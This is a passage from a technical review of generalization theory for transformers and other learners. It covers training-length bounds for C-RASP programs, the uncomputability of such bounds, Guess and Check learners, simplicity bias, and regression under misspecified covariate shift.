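The same z has to work for both models, which may attend to different tokens. Suppose f averages over the a's and b's, g averages over the b's and c's, and x contains 1,000 a's, 1,000 b's and a billion c's. An input with one a, one b and 99 c's is short enough, and it gives f exactly the right average and g a close enough one, with b's making up 1% instead of 0.0001%. In general, Izzo and colleagues need about 1/ε tokens to reproduce one model's average and up to about 1/ε² to reproduce both. They also keep the last τ tokens of x unchanged and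 choose a length for z that matches the periodic position vectors.

### The bound for one layer

The one-layer models round numbers below 2⁻ᵖ to zero. They multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the length t, so a token whose score is g below the highest has a relative weight of t^(−g). The logit margin γ is the smallest nonzero gap between two possible scores. Once t reaches 2^(p/γ), the weights of all tokens below the highest score round to zero, and attention becomes a plain average over the top-scoring tokens. With p = 8, this happens at length 256 for a margin of 1, at 65,536 for a margin of ½ and at about 4.3 billion for a margin of ¼.

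Up to a constant factor, the training length that suffices is

max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷v⁶τ²/ε² ),

where v is the number of different tokens and L measures the size of the weights. Halving ε multiplies the second term by 4, doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. The first term only ensures that attention has become a plain average, which may happen at much shorter lengths.

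This bound assumes that f and g nearly agree on every short input, while training normally controls only the average error. Izzo and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for average error, assuming that the tokens of each sequence are drawn independently, with token frequencies that are themselves random. If the average error is at most ε at all lengths up to a longer threshold, the error at any length is at most of order √ε, so an error of 0.0001 in training allows errors of about 0.01. Any such guarantee must assume some link between short and long sequences. If sequences of up to a million tokens used one half of the vocabulary and longer ones used the other half, training on the shorter sequences would give no information about the second half.

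### The bound for two layers

For two layers, Izzo and colleagues drop the rounding and use no position vectors. Position enters only through φ in the first layer, the only term multiplied by the logarithm of the position. At position i, a nearby token then has a weight of about i^φ, while the rest of the input has a total weight proportional to i. As i grows, nearby tokens receive nearly all of the weight if φ is above 1, almost none if it is below 1, and part of it if it is exactly 1.

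The second layer averages over outputs of the first, which depend on the recent tokens and on the frequencies of all tokens so far. A shorter input must therefore preserve both local neighbourhoods and the way the frequencies change along the sequence. Izzo and colleagues keep random blocks of consecutive tokens, because picking individual tokens at random would destroy the neighbourhoods. They show that the expected error is small, so at least one choice of blocks works. With about n tokens kept, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many tokens.

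The resulting training length is at most of order

(C/ε)^max(1/γ, 3).

C can grow exponentially with the norms of the first layer's weights, but only polynomially with the vocabulary, the distance τ and most of the second layer's weights. The margin γ is now the gap between the two largest values among 1 and the values of φ in a first-layer head. A small gap is a problem because the influence of the second-largest value, relative to the largest, is about i^(−γ). For γ = 0.1, this is still 25% after a million tokens.

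Izzo and colleagues apply the bound to a task in which the model finds all earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and returns the frequencies of the tokens that followed them. A heuristic calculation gives ε^(−ck²) as a sufficient length for an error of ε, where c is a constant. If c were 1, the sufficient length for an error of 0.1 would be 10⁴ for k = 2 and 10⁹ for k = 3.

Izzo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task and one-layer transformers on two others. One was to average the tokens at every Δth position, and the other was to compute sin(ωr), where r is the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s divided by their sum. In all three tasks, the test loss rose with length and then levelled off. This plateau was lower after training on longer sequences and higher for larger Δ, ω, k or vocabulary. With Δ = 5, the trained model spread its attention almost equally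 over the correct positions and gave almost none to the others, as the one-layer proof assumes. The experiments support the direction of each effect but don't test the exponents. They also leave open whether the margins matter in practice.

### No computable bound from two layers on

Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that general C-RASP programs have no computable bound on the required training length, even with only two layers. A computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs accept the same strings. Yang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide even whether a single program accepts at least one string.

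The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Any polynomial equation can be broken down into simpler equations of the form x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. Yang and colleagues assign each variable a letter and represent its value by the number of times that letter occurs in a string. A program can then check the first two kinds of equation by comparing counts.

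Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them. The solution is to put a multiplication table into the string. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program has to check that every block contains as many z's as there are x's at the start. It can't reset a count after each block, so the letters Z cancel the z's that came before. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Further comparisons ensure that the letters come in the right order.

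The full program checks that the input has one such segment for each step, separated by a special symbol, and that each variable has the same value in every segment. It therefore accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

Two layers are enough because the string can also contain intermediate results. To remove a layer, Yang and colleagues give each position a label for the result of an inner comparison and have the program check that all labels are correct. This changes which strings the program accepts, but not whether it accepts any.

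Even a small equation can require very long strings. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A string that encodes this solution must contain a letter for every unit of x², so it has more than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters. On all shorter strings, the program for this equation gives the same answers as a program that rejects every string.

The result also applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except in the sums inside attention. These transformers recognize exactly the languages that C-RASP programs with the same number of layers define.

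### Why the two-layer bounds still hold

The reduction depends on exact comparisons, such as whether there is exactly one more y than Y. Chen and colleagues' two-layer class has no constant terms, so it can't express the programs used in this proof.

In the models of Izzo and colleagues, the obstacle is the Lipschitz condition on the maps that follow attention. Attention turns counts into fractions, and in an input of a million tokens, one extra letter changes a fraction by only about 0.000001. A map with limited slope changes its output by almost as little, but an exact comparison needs a jump from "no" to "yes". Yang and colleagues point out that all known translations of C-RASP into transformers use a step function, rounding or layer normalization, which can jump or become arbitrarily steep. Izzo and colleagues' guarantee also allows an error of order ε, while the uncomputability theorem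 concerns exact agreement.

### Programs that count only up to a threshold

Yang and colleagues also identify a fragment of C-RASP that has a computable bound for any number of layers. In this positive fragment, all coefficients and constants are zero or positive whole numbers, and a program can compare a sum of counts only with a constant. A program can therefore check for "at least three ones" but not "more ones than zeros", which compares two counts.

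The proof of the bound rewrites each count using only the word "earlier". For example, "at least three ones" becomes "a one now or earlier, another earlier than that, and a third earlier still". If such a formula accepts any string, it is known to accept one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's size. To compare two programs, the proof applies this result to the combined program that accepts a string when exactly one of the two does.

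The rewriting makes the formula much longer, since a threshold of one million needs a million nested steps but only 20 binary digits in the original program. The required length is therefore exponential in the size of the program. No better bound is possible in general, because the program "exactly n a's", with a as the only symbol, accepts only the string of length n. Chen and colleagues' one-layer bound of 3p² is also exponential in this sense, because p is the value of the largest number. For numbers of b binary digits, the bound is about 3 · 4ᵇ.

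The positive fragment corresponds to transformers that also round the attention weights. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive weight is 1/256. If 1,000 positions share the attention equally, each gets a weight of 0.001, which rounds down to zero. Such a transformer can attend to only a limited number of positions at once, so it can count up to a threshold but can't average over a long input. The training length it needs is exponential in a polynomial of its precision, width and depth. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives an explicit formula for these transformers.

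Real hardware also has fixed precision, but this class excludes majority, a task on which trained transformers generalized from 50 to 150 symbols in Huang and colleagues' tests. At such lengths, a model with enough bits can still average over the whole input. Fixed precision prevents this only when the input is so long that the attention weights round to zero.

### Limits on depth

The table compares the classes with known results. In the first two rows, p is the largest number in the program.

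| Class | Layers | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP with one inequality (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 3p² |
| C-RASP with K heads and no constants (Chen and colleagues) | 2 | p^(O(K)) |
| Limit Transformers with rounded attention (Izzo and colleagues) | 1 | Of order max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷v⁶τ²/ε²), with p in bits |
| Limit Transformers with Lipschitz maps (Izzo and colleagues) | 2 | Of order (C/ε)^max(1/γ, 3) |
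| Positive C-RASP, or transformers with rounded attention weights (Yang and colleagues) | Any | Exponential in size |
| General C-RASP, or transformers with precise attention sums (Yang and colleagues) | 2 or more | No computable bound |

Limiting depth alone gives a computable bound only for transformers with a single layer. With two or more layers, the class must also limit something else, such as the precision of attention, the steepness of its maps, or the kinds of counts it can compare. If attention weights are rounded, a computable bound exists for any number of layers, though it grows as layers are added.

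### Finite thresholds that no algorithm can bound

The uncomputability theorem is consistent with Theorem 7. There are finitely many C-RASP programs of each size c over a given alphabet, so the length complexity N(c) is finite. For any single size, such as c = 100, a program that prints a large enough number gives a correct bound. But as with context-free grammars, no single algorithm computes such a bound for every c.

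Huang and colleagues guarantee that their learner succeeds on every C-RASP program from some length onwards, but here too no algorithm can calculate that length from the program's size.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long strings is one reason trained transformers extrapolate only partially, for example from 50 to 150 symbols. Their theorem is weak evidence for this, because it concerns the hardest programs of each size. For majority, Chen and colleagues' bound gives a length of only 12 when the class contains one-layer programs with numbers up to 2.

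The uncomputability theorem also doesn't rule out a computable bound for learners that are allowed rare errors, as in Theorem 8. For example, a learner that rejects every string would be wrong about the program for x² = 61y² + 1, but only on a tiny fraction of the strings of any length.

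## Preferring simple models instead of excluding complex ones

A learner can avoid complicated functions without excluding them from its class by returning the simplest function that fits the data, as the minimum-complexity interpolator does. This requires an explicit measure of complexity and an intractable search. Neural networks may favor simple functions without either, because many more parameter settings compute a simple function than a complicated one. Even a random setting that fits the data may be likely to compute a simple function.

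### Guess and Check

Guess and Check is an idealized learner that draws parameter settings at random until one fits every training example. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for networks whose parameters each take one of Q values, including zero. A small teacher network produces the labels, and the learner uses a larger student network.

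A large student network can copy a small teacher in many ways. Suppose both networks have 10 inputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms, and the teacher has 3 hidden neurons while the student has 100. The student then has 1,100 parameters. It can reproduce the teacher if three of its neurons have the teacher's 30 incoming and 3 outgoing weights and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. These 130 conditions leave the other 970 parameters free. A function that needs all 100 neurons leaves none free, apart from symmetries such as reordering the neurons.

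A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least Q⁻¹³⁰. If this probability is π, Guess and Check needs about 1/π guesses on average before it finds a fit, at most. It effectively chooses from about 1/π functions drawn before it sees the data, so a version of the classical bound for finite classes applies to this smaller set. With

m ≥ (ln(1/π) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

examples, its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For Q = 256 and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives about 74,000 examples. A learner that may return any fitting student needs about 610,000 by the classical bound.

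This result covers only the training distribution. Outside the training support, the same counting can favour wrong functions. An example is again f(x) = x and the function that equals x up to 1 and 2x − 1 above 1. A student that computes f may also contain the neuron max(0, x − 1), which outputs 0 for every training input between 0 and 1. All 256 values of the neuron's outgoing weight fit the training data equally well, but only the value 0 gives f(x) = x above 1.

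### An agreement length for fixed-precision transformers

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn combine Guess and Check with a restriction that covers longer sequences. Every parameter of their transformers belongs to a fixed set of Q numbers, and each operation rounds its result to that set. The models use softmax attention and may have any number of layers, but have no position encoding, and each position attends only to earlier ones. The uncomputability theorem for general C-RASP programs doesn't apply to them.

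The central lemma gives a length C such that if two of these transformers produce the same outputs on every string of up to C symbols, they do so on every string. The proof tracks both models with one finite automaton, which moves to a permanent "disagreement" state as soon as their outputs differ. Once this automaton leaves a state, it can never return, because what each model can detect about the past only accumulates. For example, once a string has contained a b, no later symbol changes that.

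Suppose one model accepts strings that start with a and later contain a b, and the other also requires another a after that b. Only the first accepts ab. They also disagree on aaab, but its second and third a don't change the automaton's state. Deleting them gives ab, on which the models still disagree. Every symbol in a shortest string that causes disagreement must therefore change the state, so the string's length cannot exceed the automaton's height, the largest number of state changes on any path.

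Henry and colleagues bound this height in two ways, and C is the smaller of the two bounds. Let L be the number of layers, D the width and w the width per head of the teacher, with L′, D′ and w′ for the student. Let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet, and let r be one more than the number of equal positive terms that a sum can contain before it overflows. The bounds are

C₀ = r·(L·D·Q^(w+1) + L′·D′·Q^(w′+1)) + 1,

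C₁ = (rL′ + s)! / ((rL′)!·s!).

C₀ counts the questions about the past whose answers determine the outputs, such as whether at least three earlier tokens had a certain key and value. Each answer can change from "no" to "yes" only once. Counts of r or more don't need to be distinguished from each other, because the attention sum has overflowed by then. C₁ instead depends on how deeply these questions can refer to one another, and this depth increases by at most r with each layer.

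C₀ grows in proportion to depth but exponentially with the width per head, so splitting the same total width among more heads lowers it. With 256 representable numbers and heads of width 64, C₀ contains the factor 256⁶⁵, which is more than 10¹⁵⁶. C₁ doesn't depend on width. For a student with six layers and r = 100, C₁ is 180,901 with a two-symbol alphabet and about 10⁴⁶ with 26 symbols.

Any bound of this kind must depend on both precision and depth. The paper constructs pairs of two-layer models that first differ at length k + 2, using a set of numbers whose size grows in proportion to k. It also constructs a model with 2m layers that outputs 1 only at position m, so a model that always outputs 0 agrees with it on all shorter strings.

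### Student size and teacher size

The lemma assumes complete agreement up to length C, which would take every string of that length. Henry and colleagues next bound the number of random strings a learner needs for a small error at the training lengths. For a learner that may return any fitting student, they use the classical bound for finite classes. The required sample is proportional to the student's number of parameters, which grows like L′D′² when the alphabet is small. For Guess and Check, this term becomes

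L·D² + D·D′·(L + L′),

so a student's width counts once instead of squared, multiplied by the width of the teacher.

For example, suppose both models have two layers with one head each, the alphabet has two symbols, and each position has a single output. If the student has width 256 and the teacher width 8, the full formulas give 657,153 parameters for the any-fitting-model bound and 18,305 for the Guess and Check bound. The Guess and Check bound therefore requires about 36 times fewer strings. This advantage disappears if the teacher is as wide as the student.

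A small error at the training lengths must also imply a small error on longer strings. A random symbol changes the automaton's state with probability at least 1/s until the automaton reaches a state it cannot leave, so most sufficiently long strings end in such a state. For two symbols and C = 10, an error of at most 1% on random strings of up to 51 symbols guarantees an error below 3% on longer ones.

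### Trading length against the number of samples

The number and length of training strings interact. Let a(T) be the probability of at least C successes in T independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. This is a lower bound on the share of eventual disagreements that are already visible after T symbols. If the learner trains on m random strings of up to T symbols, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error at every longer length is at most

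s/(s − 1) · (B·ln Q + 3·ln(2/δ)) / (m·a(T)).

B is the parameter count from the sample bound, such as 18,305 in the example. If T is below C, a(T) is zero and no sample size gives a guarantee. The table shows the effect of longer training strings for two symbols and C = 10. The multiplier is 1/a(T), and the last column is the multiplier times the length, for comparing the total number of symbols.

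| Training length | Multiplier on the sample size | Relative number of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 51.8 | 622 |
| 15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 28 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 31 |

At length 10, a string is certain to reveal a disagreement only if all ten symbols change the state, which has probability 1/1,024 in the worst case. Doubling the length to 20 cuts the number of strings required by a factor of about 600. Beyond length 25, using longer strings increases the total number of symbols required. In general, training at length s·C uses at most twice as many symbols as training at the best length.

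Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same product m·a(T). In their construction, the start of a string selects one of d chains, and a learner can find the unknown bit at the end of that chain only from a string that completes C further steps. With 100 chains, any learner needs at least 1,250/a(T) strings to reach an average error of 1%. For this family of functions, no algorithm can avoid needing more strings when more of them are too short.

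Local attention, in which some heads attend only to the last W tokens, makes the requirements stricter. The automaton must then also store recent symbols. With two symbols, two layers and W = 1, the guaranteed chance of progress falls from ½ per symbol to ⅛ per block of three symbols.

### Experiments on length and sample size

The experiments use ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent with the Adam optimizer. There are three families of tasks:

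- Alternating blocks: whether a string of a's and b's starts with a and contains at least k blocks of equal letters.
- Alphabet: whether all k letters have appeared.
- Induction: which letters have followed earlier occurrences of the current letter.

Henry and colleagues ran each configuration with ten random seeds and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, because Guess and Check also returns only perfect fits.

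Raising k, which requires a larger teacher, increased the number and length of strings the models needed. But in the alphabet and induction tasks, raising k also enlarges the alphabet, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the teacher's size. The student's size usually had little effect. The clearest exception was the alphabet task, where extra layers made generalization much worse and extra heads improved it.

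The experiments also support the trade-off. For a fixed number of training symbols, training on fewer, longer strings gave the best results on strings five times longer than those in training. The theory doesn't give usable values for the required length, since its constants are extremely large at ordinary precision.

### Does training resemble Guess and Check?

In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) test whether the share of parameter space that solves a task predicts how well models generalize to longer inputs after training. For one-layer transformers with bounded parameters, they calculate how this share shrinks with the input length n. They then train the models on inputs of up to 51 symbols and test them at ten times that length, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

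| Task | Model | Share of parameter space | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | Positional | Constant | 100% |
| Majority | No positions | Of order 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Majority | Sinusoidal positions | Of order 1/(n³ log n) | 87.5% |
| Return the symbol at a given position k | Positional | Of order 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Return the symbol at a given position k | Modified positional | Of order 1/n | 85.1% |

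The retrieval task shows where the loss comes from. The attention score must peak at position k for every k up to n. Two combinations of parameters can shift the peak, and the score multiplies one by k² and the other by k. These combinations must therefore lie within about 1/n² and 1/n of zero, respectively, so the share of parameter settings that work is about 1/n³. Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the k² error no longer grows with length, and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.1%. Majority with sinusoidal positions is the exception to the pattern. Its share shrinks faster than without positions, but its accuracy is slightly higher.

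Other evidence shows that gradient descent can generalize much better than Guess and Check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, where a learner reconstructs a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The learned matrix is a product of several weight matrices, sometimes with activation functions between them. The test measurements are orthogonal to all the training measurements, so the training data alone don't determine the answers.

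Alexander and colleagues prove that as the weight matrices get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. This holds both with activations such as tanh and with no activation. In the simplest case, with two matrices and no activation, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so at large widths the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. Fitting some measurements then gives no information about the orthogonal ones. Gradient descent from a small starting point does well on the same problem.

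Depth has the opposite effect. Without activations and with suitable normalization, Guess and Check's generalization becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, which suits a task whose true matrix has low rank.

Experiments on ordinary networks also conflict. In 2023 work cited by Alexander and colleagues, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check generalizes about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in that comparison and found that Guess and Check did worse, especially for wide networks. Such comparisons are practical only for small problems. For instance, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses a teacher with five hidden units and accepts any student with a training loss of at most 0.01.

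### Minimum-degree interpolators

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, find that gradient training often favours a specific kind of simple function, the minimum-degree interpolator. The inputs are lists of values +1 and −1, and training includes every input except those in a held-out region. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of distinct variables, and the degree of a product is its number of variables. Among the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree interpolator is the only one that puts the least weight on the highest-degree products, then the least weight on the next degree down, and so on, where weight is the sum of squared coefficients.

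For example, the majority vote of three people is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 3. If the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, this function of degree 2 fits equally well:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

When both vote −1, the correct answer is always −1. The minimum-degree interpolator returns 1 if the third voter votes +1 and −3 if that voter votes −1, so it is wrong both times.

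Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model learns this interpolator in the limit of many features and many inputs, if the true function depends on a fixed number of variables. The model's hidden weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. Among the output weights that fit the data, gradient descent from zero finds those with the smallest norm. With d inputs, a product of degree k requires a squared norm of order dᵏ. For 100 inputs, that is about 100 for a single variable and 10,000 for a product of two, so the smallest-norm solution uses low-degree products wherever they fit the data. The proof assumes a condition on the activation function. The preference is weaker with the common ReLU activation, and with z², single variables have no advantage over products of two.

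In experiments with 15 inputs, transformers with bidirectional attention learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three tasks in the main test. They did so even on a task whose target function is unchanged by cyclic shifts of the inputs, although its minimum-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry. Ordinary multilayer networks had a weaker preference for the minimum-degree interpolator and kept part of the higher-degree solution.

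### Why the preference fails on parity

For inputs of +1 and −1, parity is the product of all the variables, so it has the highest possible degree. Suppose there are four variables and the training inputs contain at most one −1. Parity then agrees with the degree-1 function

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3,

which gives 1 when all variables are +1 and −1 when one of them is −1. With four −1s, it returns −7 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that this happens for every limit r on the number of −1s. A unique function of degree at most r fits the training data, and for the parity of k variables, with r below k, its squared error is larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r objects from k − 1. For 15 variables and r = 10, that number is 1,001 and its square is about a million.

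Length here means the number of −1s, since multiplying by +1 leaves a product unchanged. This gives a second explanation for why transformers fail on parity, besides the absence of a C-RASP program. It also shows that a function's simplicity depends heavily on how it is measured. Parity is one of the simplest functions by number of states, since a two-state automaton computes it, but one of the most complex by degree. Abbe and colleagues doubt that degree is the right form of Occam's razor for many reasoning tasks, and suggest favouring symmetry, composition or short descriptions instead.

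The same preference can help if the training data grow more complex in stages. Abbe and colleagues first trained a multilayer network on inputs with few −1s, then gradually allowed more. The network learned the parity of 30 variables this way, but not when trained on all inputs from the start, even with 100,000 examples.

### How architecture and training change the preference

Neural networks do not always prefer low-degree functions. Abbe and colleagues also trained causal transformers without position encoding on the product of two variables out of 16, with one of the two always +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores this variable. The models came close to that interpolator for most placements of the two variables, but for two placements they gave the product a weight of about one half. The preference also weakened when nearly all input variables were relevant. In that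 setting, Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained on the logical AND learned a function other than the minimum-degree interpolator, and conjectured that it was the shortest program in a language designed for transformers.

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends this work to inputs with more than two values. It also relates degree to frequency, since networks trained on continuous inputs learn slowly varying components first.

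The optimizer also affects how strongly training favors simple models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that sharpness-aware minimization, a variant of gradient descent, has a weaker simplicity bias than standard gradient descent when training transformers, and attributes its better generalization partly to this weaker bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the simplicity bias depends on design choices, particularly activation functions. The simplicity bias works well on average, but the best bias differs between tasks.

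### Larger models under distribution shift

In some theories, larger models do better on a shifted distribution, even though capacity bounds get worse with size. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) analyses random features models that already have more features than they need to fit the data. Adding more features reduces the error on both the training distribution and the shifted one, and the two errors are linearly related. For hard shifts, the slope is above 1. With a slope of 2, for example, reducing the error on the training distribution by 0.01 reduces the error on the shifted one by 0.02.

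*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) studies how model size affects error under a distribution shift of adjustable size. Its motivation is the conflict between experiments and older bounds, which become vacuous as the VC dimension grows. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) examines when linear models with excess parameters can overfit their training data and still predict well after a shift.

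All three works assume covariate shift, which the impossibility theorems show is not enough by itself, so any benefit of size also depends on the particular models and shifts. For example, adding features to the random features model helps under the shifts in the regression theory. But Abbe and colleagues show that if part of the input space never occurs in training, the model converges to the minimum-degree interpolator, which can be wrong everywhere in that part.

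Larger models can also do worse. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* cites analyses in which larger models rely more on features that are useful only in training. The results of Aaronson and colleagues are consistent with this, since their census models with the most coefficients lost the most accuracy in Texas.

### What each approach can guarantee

Preferring simple models can work in a class where restriction gives no guarantee, such as the class containing the plain sum and, for every cutoff, a version that changes on lists longer than the cutoff. But if the true function changes at a million numbers, a learner that prefers the plain sum will be wrong on longer lists until it trains on some of them. In a class with a finite threshold, every function that fits the training data past that threshold is correct, whether or not the true function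 changes.

A preference for simple models also adapts to the true function. A restricted class has to be large enough to include that function, and every learner restricted to the class then faces the same worst-case requirement on the length of training inputs. The minimum-complexity interpolator needs inputs only as long as the true function's complexity requires. But nobody has shown that gradient descent minimizes such a complexity measure for transformers in general.

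Adding a complexity penalty to the training loss makes the preference for simple models explicit, but it can move the solution away from the true parameters. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) bounds the distance between the two, with one term for sampling noise and another proportional to the penalty's weight. The bound approaches zero only if the weight shrinks as the amount of data grows.

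The joint bound of Henry and colleagues uses both approaches. Guess and Check reduces the number of strings needed, while the length C comes from the restriction to fixed precision and depends on the student's size. If the strings are shorter than C, several functions might fit even unlimited data. Guess and Check then returns the true one with a probability equal to its share of the fitting parameter settings. If that share is 90%, the learner fails one time in ten, and more strings of the same length won't lower that rate.

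## When the true function lies outside the restricted class

Every restriction on a hypothesis class risks excluding the true function. Suppose the true function is x², the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains only straight lines. The line with the lowest mean squared error is x − 1/6. Its error is at most 1/6 in the training region, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.83 instead of 9, an error 37 times as large. More data from the same region would not help, because x − 1/6 is the best line even with unlimited data.

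No other line solves the problem. Even the line that stays closest to x² from 0 to 3, which is 3x − 9/8, has an error of 1.125 at 0, 1.5 and 3. But if the true function stays within 0.01 of some line everywhere, the line fitted between 0 and 1 has an error of at most about 0.1 at x = 3. The error outside the training range therefore depends on whether the class contains a function that is nearly right both inside and outside that range. The term λ in the agnostic sparsity bound of Aaronson and colleagues measures how close the class comes to containing such a function.

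### Experiments with the wrong architecture

Ahuja and Mansouri tested four learners whose hypothesis class did not contain the true function. They trained each on sequences of up to 10 tokens.

| Source of the labels | Learner |
|---|---|
| Deep set, one hidden layer in each map | Deep set, no hidden layers |
| Transformer, one hidden layer in the output map | Recurrent network, one hidden layer in the output map |
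| State-space model, one hidden layer in the output map | Recurrent network, no hidden layers in the output map |
| Recurrent network, one hidden layer in the output map | Transformer, one hidden layer in the output map |

In all four cases, the predictions follow the true labels up to the training length and then diverge. The mismatch is the likely cause of the divergence, since the same four architectures generalized to 100 tokens when the labels came from their own class. Ahuja and Mansouri give only plots of the predictions, so we can't compare losses across the four pairs.

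Theorems 1 to 6 do not apply here because their proofs require the learned function to equal the true one on the training support, and a close approximation is not enough. Ahuja and Mansouri note that Theorem 8 can be adapted, but they don't give the argument. One way is to assume that some function in the class has a root-mean-square error of at most δ at every length, and to let the constrained learner accept a squared error of up to (δ + ε)². The rest of the proof then works as before. If no function in the cover meets this limit at every length, the set of accepted functions eventually becomes empty, which shows that the class is too small.

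### When ordinary fitting is enough

Statisticians call a model well specified if realizability holds and misspecified if it doesn't. In the well-specified case, ordinary fitting can work even far from the training data. Suppose the labels follow a straight line plus noise with variance s². With n training inputs between 0 and 1, the fitted line has an expected squared error of about 2s²/n on average over that interval and 76s²/n at x = 3. Reaching the same accuracy at x = 3 therefore takes 38 times as many examples, but the error still shrinks to zero as n grows.

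Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this result. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, which is the same as least squares when the noise is Gaussian. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, its excess loss on the test distribution is at most

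Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n.

The matrix I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, I_T measures how strongly errors in the parameters affect the test loss, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the straight-line example with test inputs at 3, this sum is 76. The theorem holds without a limit on the density ratio, the ratio of test density to training density. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method, even one designed for distribution shift, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

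They argue that well-specified models are increasingly relevant because large models can represent almost any true function. But their main theorem also requires the training loss to have a single minimum and I_S to be invertible. Large networks usually violate both conditions because many parameter settings compute the same function.

When the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters for the test distribution, even with unlimited data. Ge and colleagues study a remedy that weights each training example by the test density divided by the training density at its input. Suppose the true function is x², the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the test inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. Without weighting, the best line is x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 1/180 on the test inputs. Weighting gives zero weight to training inputs below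 0.5, so the best line becomes 1.5x − 13/24, and the test error falls to 1/2,880, a sixteenth as large.

Weighting requires knowing the density ratio, and the theorem for weighting also requires this ratio to be bounded. Weighting cannot help at x = 3, where there are no training inputs to weight. If the model is well specified, weighting has a higher error bound than ordinary maximum likelihood, so it can use data less efficiently.

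### Amplification by the density ratio

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows nothing about the test distribution. They assume that the density ratio is at most C and that a finite class H contains a function within ε of the true one at every input. With n examples, least squares then has a squared test error of order

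C·ε² + C·log(|H|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. More data removes the second term but not the first.

For example, let the true function be 0 everywhere, with ε = 0.1 and C = 25. All test inputs come from a rare region that has a training probability of 4%. The class contains two functions:

| | Value on common inputs | Value on rare inputs | Squared error in training | Squared error in test |
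|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Function B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

Least squares picks B because B has slightly lower training error, but B's test error is 24 times that of A. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They prove that the test error can be arbitrarily close to C·ε², even with unlimited data and only two functions in the class.

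*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) splits the test error to show where the amplification comes from. If f is the true function, g a good approximation in the class and h the learned function, the squared test error is

E[(g − f)²] + E[(h − g)²] + 2·E[(g − f)(h − g)].

With A as g and B as h, the three terms are 0.01, 0.152 and 0.078. The last term can also reduce the error, because it is negative if the two differences tend to have opposite signs. The paper concerns active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to label. In the example, if half the training inputs came from the rare region, B would have a training error of 0.12 and least squares would pick A.

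Amortila and colleagues address this problem with disagreement-based regression, which needs no new data. It compares each function with every other function in the class, counting only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, and picks the function whose worst result in these comparisons is best. A and B differ by 0.1 on common inputs and by 0.39 on rare ones, so a threshold of 0.3 counts only the rare inputs, where A is far more accurate.

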